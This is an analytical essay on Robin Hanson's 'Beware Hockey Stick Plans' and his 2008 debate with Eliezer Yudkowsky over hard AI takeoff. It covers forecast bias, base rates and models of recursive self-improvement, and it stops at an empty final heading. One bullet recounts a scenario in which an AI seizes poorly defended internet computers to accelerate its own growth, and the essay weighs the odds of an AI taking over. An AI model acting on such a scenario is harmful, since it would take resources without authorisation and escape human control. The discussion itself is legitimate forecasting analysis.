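# "Beware Hockey Stick Plans": Robin Hanson's warning against forecasts of a sudden AI takeoff

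## The 2008 debate and the business forecasts behind the phrase

On 4 December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson published a short blog post, "Beware Hockey Stick Plans", during a debate about whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself explosively. Hanson compared forecasts of such an explosion to start-up business plans that project a few slow years and then a leap in sales. He argued that anyone can build a model in which growth explodes, and that such a model is weak evidence about whether growth will explode.

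Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist and a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later collected the posts, with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller, in the ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI's very fast rise from modest ability to far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman AI that takes hours to weeks, too fast for people to react. The mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Scott Alexander later argued in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the speed matters because a slow takeoff lets people test AIs that are slightly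 below human level and win governments' support, while a sudden foom gives little warning.

### "Flatline or FOOM"

Two days before Hanson's post, Yudkowsky had published *Hard Takeoff*. It starts from two rough observations about the past. Roughly constant pressure from natural selection improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or rising pace. Human brains, which stayed roughly the same, then built up knowledge at an exponential rate or faster. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own thinking is different because each improvement also makes it better at improving itself, while natural selection and human brains stayed about the same as they produced these gains.

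Yudkowsky expected a loop of that kind either to stall, as improvements failed to yield further improvements, or to accelerate out of control. He thought steady growth at a pace people can follow was unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate through every change of hardware and method.

The loop was his main reason for expecting a jump, but he gave others:

- Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and much of their brain anatomy, yet differ enormously in what they can do, which he took as a light hint that general intelligence has a threshold.
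- A slowly improving AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many. The extra hardware could tip it into fast growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction although each atom behaves as before.
- Processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times, so an AI that used its hardware well might think far faster than a person.
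- At some point an AI would learn to do AI research itself. Yudkowsky's test was whether it could rewrite the field's standard textbook, and this was where he placed the real foom.

Yudkowsky thought a takeoff involved too many possible jumps and bottlenecks for any mathematics to predict its course in numbers, so he kept to qualitative predictions. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that someone who cannot do the calculation should say "I don't know what will happen" rather than call the middle course unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a separate problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit Earth. He wrote that his "flatline or FOOM" analysis amounted only to the claim that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole": it would be either so slow as to look stuck or so fast as to be foom. A wiki entry, *Narrow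 window argument against continuous takeoff*, has since given the claim a name. The reply does separate the two problems, but Yudkowsky relied on intuition for the width of the window, because he had no calculation for AI comparable to the one an astronomer can do for the asteroid's gap.

Hanson quoted the keyhole lines at the top of his post the next day. The post then makes these claims, in this order:

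- Business plans of the dot-com years were notorious for a slow start followed by a leap into the stratosphere, and a forecast of foom has the same shape.
- Explosive growth is rare among investments, nations and species, and the silence of the universe suggests that it is rare elsewhere too.
- Feedback loops, in which one kind of growth makes other growth easier, are ordinary in economics, so finding them in AI is no special reason to expect an explosion.
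- The best evidence that growth can accelerate for long is human history, where the acceleration came in three sudden jumps, so further jumps are likelier than a smooth speeding-up.
- The next jump will probably be worldwide, unless information turns out to be about as hard to share as it was between humans and chimpanzees.

### The curve and the reasons for drawing it

Hanson had used a venture capital example before. In the 12 November post that opens the ebook, he asks the reader to imagine being an investor considering a plan from a fictional firm, UberTool. The firm will spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that the firm had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for building better tools and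 gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart never promised to take over the world, and his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Adams (2014), in *Why your Venture Capital Proforma Should Look Like a Hockey Stick*, describes the hockey stick to founders as a graph in which a period of low or no growth forms the shaft and a period of rapid growth forms the blade. Adams defends this shape for a pro forma (a projected financial statement), arguing that venture capital requires such growth and that investors dislike returns too small to justify the investment as much as they dislike wild optimism.

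Weinberger (2001), a satirical guide to writing business plans, shows how the return investors require becomes a forecast. Venture capitalists want at least ten times their money back within five years. A founder who sells 20% of a company for $10 million therefore needs that stake to be worth $100 million in five years, and the whole company $500 million. The founder puts this figure in the financial projections at the end of the plan, and remarks that a mere 1% of the market would be a very conservative estimate. The serious point is that the height of the hockey stick's blade comes from what investors need, with no information about customers.

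In *Strategy to beat the odds*, Bradley, Hirt and Smit (2018) attribute the position of the bend to how large companies plan. Managers may be discussing a five-year strategy, but everyone in the room knows that the first-year budget is what counts. They compete for next year's resources and put off the hard choices, so the plan shows a dip next year followed by success. Some expect to be running something else by the time that success is due. In the McKinsey podcast *Measuring your strategy's odds of success*, Smit says more bluntly that people promise the uptick to get the money now.

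Hanson quotes advice from Michael Copeland's *How to Make Your Business Plan the Perfect Pitch* (2005), an article in the magazine Business 2.0. Copeland told founders to keep their estimates of market size conservative and, if the company was very young, to admit that they could not calculate one. He warned that "tossing out ridiculous hockey-stick estimates will only undermine the credibility" of the rest of the plan. This warning is about market size, but the next passage also covers sales. In it, an investor at Redpoint Ventures complains about start-ups that misjudge how fast they can raise revenue, and Copeland recommends projecting only three or four years ahead.

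This is advice on how to keep an investor reading. It offers some evidence against hockey stick forecasts, because it shows that professionals had learned to distrust them, but it doesn't show how often they come true. That would require data on how founders' forecasts compare with their results and on how often companies grow that much at all.

### How founders' forecasts turn out

The most useful study for the purpose is Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand's *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (2007). It uses forecasts that private American companies with venture funding made for one to five years ahead. Public companies rarely publish anything beyond a year or two, so earlier research had little to say about the far end of the curve. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias* reports the main results:

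| Error in the forecast | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, all firms | 35% too high | 67% too high | 122% too high |
| Revenue, biotechnology firms | 49% too high | – | 305% too high |
| Revenue, retail firms | 41% too low | – | 3% too high |

Five-year profit forecasts were, on average, more than double what the firms went on to earn. The errors in the revenue forecasts are more informative about the shape of the curve. Across the whole sample, revenue forecasts were slightly too low for the first year and far too high for the fifth, so they had more of a hockey stick shape than actual revenue did.

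IESE Insight suggests that founders forecast modest early revenue to look careful and to show that they need fresh capital, and forecast high later profits to attract the next round of investors. The bias was much larger where outsiders could not easily check a firm's assets. Profit forecasts in biotechnology, where a firm's value lies in patents and research, were eight times as biased as those in retail.

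Founders also mislead themselves. Cassar (2010), in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, studied people who were still trying to start a business. They overestimated their chances of getting one running, and those who did get one running had overestimated its later sales and employment. Those who had prepared projected financial statements were more over-optimistic about sales. Cassar had expected this, reasoning that planning leads people to take what psychologists call the inside view, in which they forecast from the details of their own case without looking at how similar cases went. If that is right, writing down a coherent path to success makes success seem more likely than it is, even to a writer who isn't trying to persuade anyone.

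European data give a milder picture. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* describes research that combined two experiments with entrepreneurs and annual revenue forecasts from the portfolios of two large venture capital firms, with companies in Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Switzerland. On average the forecasts overshot the next year's revenue by about 22%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game*. This differs from the American finding that one-year revenue forecasts run slightly low. The European forecasts all date from after the first funding round, when founders are reporting to investors they already have, which may explain some of the difference.

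The same study found that hired chief executives overshot their forecasts by more than founders did. Frederik Anseel, who co-wrote it, suggests in UNSW's *How investors and entrepreneurs can play an accurate forecasting game* (2021) that this is because hired executives have shorter career horizons in the venture. As with the managers' plans for a dip followed by success, the person who makes the promise leaves before it falls due.

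How far this applies to AI depends on why the business forecasts were wrong. Yudkowsky had noted in a comment on the UberTool post that people in the venture business have a motive to exaggerate. If salesmanship explains the errors, they are weaker evidence against forecasters who aren't raising money. Cassar's result suggests that salesmanship is only part of the explanation. But Hanson's own argument relies mainly on the rarity of explosive growth, which does not depend on anyone's motives.

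### How often growth of that size happens

Bradley and colleagues, partners at the consulting firm McKinsey, ranked 2,393 of the world's largest companies by economic profit, the profit left after a company has paid for its capital. The top fifth averaged $1.4 billion a year, while the middle three fifths averaged $47 million. Of 1,435 companies that began in the middle, 8% had reached the top fifth ten years later, 14% had fallen to the bottom fifth, and 78% were still in the middle.

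They also print a chart of one multinational, whose identity they disguise. The company planned for a breakout in 2011, but its results were flat. It drew a new hockey stick every year from 2012 to 2015, while actual earnings stayed level and eventually declined. On the chart, the plans rise one after another from the flat line of actual earnings. Their name for this pattern is a "hairy back". Bradley says on McKinsey's podcast that it happens because companies combine a bold forecast with a timid plan.

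The 8% figure measures how rare the outcome is. It does not show that 92% of hockey stick forecasts fail, because many of the 1,435 companies may never have predicted a leap. Measuring the forecasts' accuracy would require the plans as well as the results. The hairy back compares the two, but only for a single company that was chosen because it made the point.

The McKinsey figures also show how much a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases, can shift once one knows more about the case. Companies in the middle that made one or two of five "big moves", such as a steady programme of acquisitions or unusually heavy capital spending, had a 17% chance of reaching the top. Those that made three had a 47% chance. These odds were calculated after the decade had ended, when it was clear which companies had carried their moves through. Even so, the nearly sixfold difference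 between 8% and 47% is a reason to treat the 8% as a starting point.

Start-ups are closer to what Hanson had in mind. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compared what investors put into and got out of every American start-up that received its first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and that group produced about half of all the gross returns. Kerr and his colleagues had to estimate the value of many acquisitions and dormant firms, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. Because more than half of their investments lose money, investors need the few winners to be very large, which explains why they insist on hockey-stick forecasts.

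Hanson wrote of returns much higher than fivefold, with million-dollar investments that give billions in profits, a return of a thousand times or more. Even Sequoia Capital's famous investment in Google returned less than that. The venture capital firm put in $12.5 million in 1999, and by the time it sold out in 2005 the stake had been worth over $4 billion, or 320 times the cost.

Kerr and colleagues had the records of one successful venture firm whose partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The scores of the companies that went on to do extremely well were statistically no different from those of the failures and the mediocre, and the correlation between score and return was 0.1. The test covers only companies that the firm had already decided to back, so the partners may have been quite good at rejecting hopeless plans. But among the plans they accepted, how convincing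 a plan looked was almost no help in predicting which one would take off. This fits Hanson's remark that new ventures "rarely lack for coherent stories."

In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would never take off in this way. But he added that some companies do create enormous demand for their products, and that no universal law of diminishing returns had prevented Microsoft or Google from existing, whatever foolish claims other dot-com firms had made.

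## Why a count of explosive models is not a probability

Hanson answered the keyhole argument with a parody. He imagined founders who had analysed many models of demand for their product, leaving out only those in which demand shrinks or outgrows world output. In almost all the models, demand grew either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow models and soon make billions in the fast ones. The founders conclude that the venture is a great investment even if there is only a 0.1% chance that a fast model is correct.

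The founders' arithmetic is correct. If the fast case pays $2 billion, a 0.1% chance of it is worth $2 million, twice the stake, and the venture would break even at a chance of one in 2,000. But if only one such venture in a million pays that much, the expected payoff is $2,000. The case for investing therefore depends on the 0.1%, and the founders have no source for that figure. It only looks modest compared with the large share of models that are fast.

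The split between slow and fast models comes from compounding. After twenty years, a market that grows 2% a year is about 1.5 times as large, while one that grows 50% a year is about 3,300 times as large. Only a limited range of growth rates leads to anything in between, so a founder in any industry, from umbrellas to software, could run the analysis and find the same two classes.

Hanson's argument has four steps:

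1. A survey of possible models will turn up many in which growth explodes.
2. In the real cases that Hanson lists, from investments to the silent universe, explosive growth is rare.
3. Where the survey and the record of comparable cases disagree, the record is the better guide.
4. So someone who has only the survey should think an explosion unlikely.

Hanson leaves the third step unstated. Most of the later dispute concerns that step and the question of which cases are comparable.

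Yudkowsky's reply about Microsoft and Google concerns the second step. Hanson agreed that some things explode, but said that "the mere ability to find models wherein an explosion happens says little" about whether one will. This is a weaker claim than the one in a later summary by the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Beware Hockey Stick Plans*, which said that such models have almost never come true, so some part of the reasoning is probably wrong. Hanson's reply requires only that the model be poor evidence, even if its reasoning contains no error.

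Bayes' rule shows how weakly an explosive model supports the claim that a venture will explode. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Any venture that is going to explode can presumably produce an explosive model. If nearly every other venture can too, this ratio is close to one, and a chance of one in a million barely changes. If only one in a hundred of these other ventures could produce such a model, the chance would rise to about one in 10,000, and the expected return on the stake would be $200,000. Investors would still need evidence five times as strong to break even.

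### Spreading belief over doubling times

The share of models that explode also depends on how one measures the range of possibilities. Take the time in which a self-improving AI doubles its abilities, and suppose a forecaster knows only that it lies between one hour and 100 years. Having no reason to favour any value, the forecaster spreads belief evenly. The result depends on what "evenly" refers to:

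| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of a doubling time under one year |
|---|---|
| Years per doubling | 1% |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | 66% |
| Doublings per year | 99.99% |

In the top row, one year is about a hundredth of the range. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold step counts equally. A year has about 8,766 hours and a century about 876,600, so the chance is ln(8,766) ÷ ln(876,600), or 9.08 ÷ 13.68, which is 66%. Doublings per year, the reciprocal of the doubling time in years, run from 0.01 to 8,766, and nearly all of that range lies above one.

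The forecaster knows the same amount about AI in each row. This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no relevant evidence should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The one real advantage of the logarithmic scale is that it gives the same answer for the doubling time and its inverse. But the answer still depends on where the range ends. Changing the minimum to one day lowers the 66% to 56%, and changing it to one second raises it to 79%.

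People who work on the question don't even agree about which models are common. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* contrasts Yudkowsky's view with the opposing view that attempts to model takeoff mathematically usually produce a soft takeoff. The entry tentatively attributes the opposing view to the AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano.

### The antiprediction

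Yudkowsky thought his own claim needed little evidence because it ruled out only a small region of possibilities. He called such a claim an antiprediction in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), published five days after Hanson's post. In his example, a reporter asked a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery, and the man put them at fifty-fifty: "either I win or I don't." He had counted two outcomes where the lottery has millions. Telling him that he won't win takes no special knowledge, though it may sound like a bold prediction. Hanson's imaginary founders make much the same mistake when they treat "slow" and "fast" as if the labels determined their probabilities.

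Yudkowsky applied the idea to the speed of takeoff. A week contains about 10^49 Planck times, a tiny unit derived from the constants of nature. He argued that the pace of human life isn't special on an exponential scale from the Planck time to the age of the universe. So an AI that fooms at all, starting on 2 GHz processors, will probably do it in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19. At two billion operations a second, those limits are about six days and 160 years. A faster AI would overtake a slow one. Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story" and offered it as an illustration.

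The estimate is conditional on an AI fooming, so it does not give the probability that one will. Someone could accept the estimate and still think, as Hanson does, that a foom is very unlikely.

How much of the scale the middle covers depends on the scale chosen, as it did with doubling times. The stretch from a week to a century covers about 6% of Yudkowsky's exponential scale, which starts at the Planck time, far shorter than any processor's cycle. It covers 14% if the scale starts at one cycle of a 2 GHz chip, and 28% if the scale runs from one second to a million years.

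Also, a lottery machine makes every combination equally likely, and takeoff has no equivalent. Carl Shulman raised a related problem in the comments. Yudkowsky had antipredicted that aliens would have no sense of humour, since minds with one fill a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Shulman answered that useful traits will be common however small a part they fill, and gave the example of rhyme, which makes verse easier to remember. Another commenter doubted that humour would be useful to many kinds of mind, but Shulman's point also applies to speed. If an AI has to wait for new chips or experimental results, those delays could put its progress on a human timescale.

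A reader's comment on LessWrong, *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman in less than a week?*, objects that only the full claim, that the transition takes either less than a week or more than a century, is an antiprediction. Expecting it to take less than a week requires further evidence. Yudkowsky's remark about faster AIs is meant to support the shorter time, but it assumes that a fast AI starts soon enough to overtake the slower ones. An AI that needs five years will finish first if its fastest rival starts six years later.

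Yudkowsky was also confident because his arguments were alternatives. Rapid self-improvement, a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, or a sudden gain in hardware could each produce a hard takeoff without the others. If three independent routes had a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 27%, so the whole case doesn't fail if one part does. But the 10% needs a source as much as the founders' 0.1% does, because each route is still a model, and listing models doesn't show how likely they are.

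In the same thread, a commenter named Phil complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that foom was possible as if this proved it inevitable. In a reply that is evidently his, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly taking over the world at under 1%, but said even 1% would be serious. So he did not think a small probability justified ignoring a very large stake. He objected to the founders' probabilities because they had made them up.

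Yudkowsky bet the other way. He accepted $10 from a commenter called Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without attention to its safety and the world survived. The bet measures his confidence only loosely, since he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI.

### Investments, nations, species and the silent universe

Hanson's case for a low probability depends on his comparisons, which vary considerably in strength. Investments are the best comparison because there are many of them and people record the results. Very few have ever returned a thousandfold. But returns measure money, and the size of the market limits them, so they are only indirect evidence about how quickly a machine's abilities can grow.

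Hanson wrote that few nations ever grow a thousandfold or accelerate for long. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or roughly 350 years at 2% a year and a century at 7%. Such growth is therefore rare partly because nations don't last long enough and grow slowly even when things go well. The rarity of long acceleration is more relevant, because nations have had many chances to turn growth into faster growth.

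The claim about species is doubtful as it stands. Any species that began with a few hundred members and now has millions has grown more than a thousandfold. Sustained growth is rare, since most populations soon run into limits on food or space. This gives us reason to expect limits in general, but it doesn't show where they lie for an AI. Humans are also the most obvious exception among large animals, and Yudkowsky drew his argument from the human case.

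The silent universe is the weakest comparison. If AIs often exploded and spread through space, astronomers might expect to see signs of it. But a visible explosion requires life to arise on a planet, become intelligent, build such an AI and then expand on a detectable scale. If life is very rare, the sky would be silent even if every AI that a civilisation built exploded. The silence is also little evidence about speed, since a civilisation that expanded slowly for a million years would be as visible as one that had exploded in a week.

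### Which comparisons are allowed

In a 2005 mailing-list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson had already shared an account by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the inside view and the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. Yudkowsky accepted the value of such records where they exist. He wrote that if he had seen how a hundred planets in our situation turned out, he would be talking about that instead. He and Hanson disagreed about what to do without such a record.

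Hanson gave his answer the day before the hockey-stick post, in *Test Near, Apply Far*. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Likewise, he thought someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great leaps should test it on ordinary insights, because there are too few Einsteins. "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms", he wrote, so people should insist that new ideas prove useful on familiar problems before applying them to remote ones.

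Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have applied to the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas an observer could have tested beforehand. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers might not have had enough to make a decent forecast. This is a concession, because it means a careful forecaster who follows the rule can miss the kind of event Yudkowsky was warning about. It doesn't show that another method would have done better, since an observer free to invent theories could also have predicted many things that never happened.

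In a 2013 Econlib post, an economist applied the preference for evidence more strictly than Hanson did. The economist agreed that a superintelligence, if one came, would arrive gradually, but was surprised that Hanson found the idea plausible at all, because "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." By that standard, an observer before humans existed would have had no reason to expect them. Under Hanson's rule, a forecaster can reason about unprecedented things as long as the concepts used have worked elsewhere.

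Yudkowsky's longer reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, argues that past data usually fit several theories that disagree about the future. His example was a model from growth economics in which people get new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. The modellers then use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Data that fit the model support that conclusion, but they would support it equally well if ideas arose in some other way.

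His more important example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. One can read it as a trend over calendar time, as the result of ever larger investment with diminishing returns, or as the work of human researchers who think at a fixed speed. All three readings fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts for when the researchers themselves run on faster chips, and there was no data yet on that case.

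Hanson answered that economists had spent decades checking their concepts against data and one another, while Yudkowsky was asking people to trust new ones of his own. He offered his paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* as an early, crude attempt at a better approach. Yudkowsky objected that it included machine workers getting cheaper over time but left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a standard model before it too became untested. Hanson said there was no sharp line, and that confidence should fall as a model moves further from the problems people have tested it on. He also allowed that research might respond to faster workers differently from other kinds of labour.

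That is sensible, but it makes the rule hard for outsiders to apply, because two people can disagree about how far a model has moved. Steve, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suggested that academics insist on tested models partly to stop people from picking whichever model leads to a gripping conclusion. If so, breaking the rule is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove an error.

Economists' models don't settle the matter in Hanson's favour either. A comment in a later LessWrong discussion, *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, quotes a claim from a report on AI and economic growth that "a wide range of growth models" predict explosive growth. These models come from the field Hanson trusts, which makes them better evidence than models invented for the occasion, but their number adds little if they share the same untested assumption. A comment under one of Hanson's own posts defends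 economists for avoiding models that explode, because models explode easily and reality apparently does not. But if economists discard such models because of the historical record, the lack of explosive growth in the remaining models adds no evidence beyond that record.

Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* proposes working out roughly what would physically happen before choosing a comparison. If a nuclear war would kill everyone within minutes, past economic growth is the wrong record to consult. This method works for nuclear weapons because people understand the blast. With AI, the mechanism itself is in dispute, and every founder with a hockey-stick plan could claim that the usual odds don't apply because of how the business works.

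Hanson quoted the tennis complaint in *Foom Debate, Again* and denied that he had one true analogy. He had chosen past events that resembled a foom in their result, a sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy, and called them a "useful if weak" guide. He counted three in a few million years, during which many dozens of factors that affect growth had come and gone. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, he argued, so it was unlikely to cause a foom unless economists had reason to think it special. If "many dozens" means sixty and each event had one main cause, then 5% of the factors caused a foom. That rate covers any great acceleration, including one that takes centuries, so the chance of a single AI taking over in a weekend would be lower. Even so, 5% is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which the founders' stake was worth $2,000.

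## Feedback loops and the historical record of growth

Hanson gave four examples from growth economics to support his remark that feedback loops are ordinary. A larger population contains more people who might invent something. Cheaper transport lets firms serve larger regions and gain from scale. Tougher equipment opens up more land to farm and mine, and cheaper data storage lets companies study more of what they do. Hanson explained the transport loop in the comments. Larger markets allow more specialised firms, and some of those firms specialise in improving transport.

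Yudkowsky answered that these were cascades, in which one thing leads to another. He used "recursion" to mean that the final output of a process changes the process itself, as when minds that evolution produced start designing minds. He tried to make this precise the next day in a post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

### Bonds and chip engineers

The post begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends that too, and claims to have discovered recursion. After t years, the friend has earned a total of $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t. By contrast, if someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holdings grow by 4% a year and double about every 17 years. Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to imagine a $10,000 windfall. It raises all later earnings if the owner habitually invests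 half of any extra money, but makes no lasting difference if the owner buys $100 of bonds a year regardless.

In symbols, a process with output y = F(t) becomes dy/dt = F(y), so growth depends on the output accumulated so far rather than on time. A straight line, y = At, becomes dy/dt = Ay, which is exponential growth.

Yudkowsky then applied this to Moore's law. A commenter had argued that Moore's law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky doubted it, guessing that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and fall to 17 if they received sealed machines from ten years in the future. But if the engineers were simulated minds running on the chips they designed, each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of their thinking. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the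 one after that four and a half, and the total would never exceed three years. If y is the thinking time the engineers have accumulated and chip speed is e^y, then dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at time C.

Yudkowsky noted that physical limits rule out infinite computation, but that even a stall in progress would look short from outside. He imagined chip progress stopping in 2020 for ten years of the engineers' time. If the engineers had started at human speed in 2008, eight doublings would have made them 256 times faster by 2020, so those ten years would pass in about two weeks of ordinary time.

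The scenario illustrated how much sustained feedback can change a growth curve. He said it was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and it left out smarter minds, which he considered the interesting part of the problem.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson complained that the meaning of recursion kept changing. He said nobody yet knew which AI projects would be recursive if the word meant accelerating growth, or which loops would accelerate if it meant a loop of things that help one another grow. Yudkowsky replied that recursion describes a difference between two versions of a system, and that the practical question was whether giving Intel far better computers would transform its progress or barely affect it. Hanson asked where the line between those two effects was and said he could not see how to draw it except in a very simple model.

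The notation is also a problem, because F(t) gives a level while F(y) gives a rate. That works for the simulated engineers, because chip speed is the rate at which they accumulate thinking time, but not in general. Yudkowsky also used the example of y = t², turning it into dy/dt = y², which becomes infinite in finite time. But t² grows at a rate of 2t, and replacing t with y in that rate gives dy/dt = 2y, which is ordinary exponential growth. The result therefore depends on whether y replaces t in the formula for the level or in the formula for the rate.

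Feedback can greatly speed up growth without making it explode. Suppose the original curve is y = √t, the recursive version is dy/dt = √y, and both equal 1 at t = 1. By t = 100, the original has reached 10 and the recursive version about 2,550. Yudkowsky's equations therefore contradict his claim that the recursive version will be slower than the original when returns are less than proportional.

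Hanson also objected that the model was "extremely stark" and omitted what even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in the post, noting that cheaper computing would also let the simulated civilisation create more researchers.

They also disagreed about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky attributed much of the diminishing returns in human economies to bad incentives, unwieldy organisations, regulation and taxes, which a single mind would not have. Hanson answered that a fundamental cause is that people take the easy gains first. A single mind looking for ways to improve itself would also find the easy ones first. The question is then whether an AI gets better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

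### The exponent

A simple equation can model the feedback between an AI's ability and its further progress. Suppose ability A starts at 1 and grows at the rate dA/dt = 0.1 × A^p, with t in years. The exponent p combines how much ability helps further progress with how much harder that progress becomes.

| Exponent p | First doubling | Time to reach 100 | Growth rate at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 180 years | 1% a year |
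| 1 | 6.9 years | 46 years | 10% a year |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 18 years | 100% a year |

All three cases have a feedback loop, because greater ability speeds up progress. With p = 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls over time. With p = 1 it stays constant, and with p = 1.5 ability becomes infinite at year 20. Hanson was therefore right that we can predict little about growth just from finding a loop, and Yudkowsky was right that a strong enough loop changes the kind of curve. The first doubling takes between six and eight years in every case, so the three would be hard to tell apart from early data.

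### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers now try to measure something close to this exponent. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time total research effort doubles. They consider the case where AI systems do all of this research on a fixed stock of computers. Software quality A would then be proportional to E^r, where E is the total effort so far, and E would grow at a rate proportional to A, which gives p = 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential at r = 1, and r = 2 corresponds to the table's bottom row.

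Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for improvements that these measures miss, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments and a software-only explosion would happen without that growth. In the equation, this range corresponds to values of p from 0, which gives a straight line, to 1.5.

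The exponent determines the shape of the curve, but the speed of growth also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and unless r fell, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 81 days. Training time could slow this down. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

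Estimates that count computing power as part of the research effort are lower. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI used OpenAI's growth since 2022. On their figures, software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give computing power two thirds of the weight in research, so research effort grew at 1.15 a year and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. If computing power then stops growing and only the number of AI researchers rises, the effective return falls to a third of that, about 0.3. The same adjustment brings all their other estimates below 1.

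That adjustment assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this assumption with two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, so an intelligence explosion could happen. The other model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments and finds that the two hardly replace each other at all, so a lack of computing power would soon limit what additional AI researchers could do.

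*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the gain in AI capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI. Growth explodes if the product exceeds one. Better algorithms add about 6.5 points on a capability index from Epoch AI for each unit of (logarithmic) efficiency. If the return to research is one, each extra point would have to add about 15% to research effort to reach the threshold. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress puts the actual gain below that. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so AI would have to triple effective research effort every year to reach the threshold.

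These results are not enough to support a forecast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and computing power grew together over the period the estimates cover, so their effects are hard to separate. Research effort is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill note that language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible. They propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. Until someone runs that experiment, Hanson's warning applies to this literature too. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation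 would make the guesses look like evidence.

Still, when Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether AI had a special kind of feedback loop, nobody had estimated the loop's strength. Current estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, which makes one look much less far-fetched than Hanson's comparison with start-ups suggested.

### Tasks that stay slow

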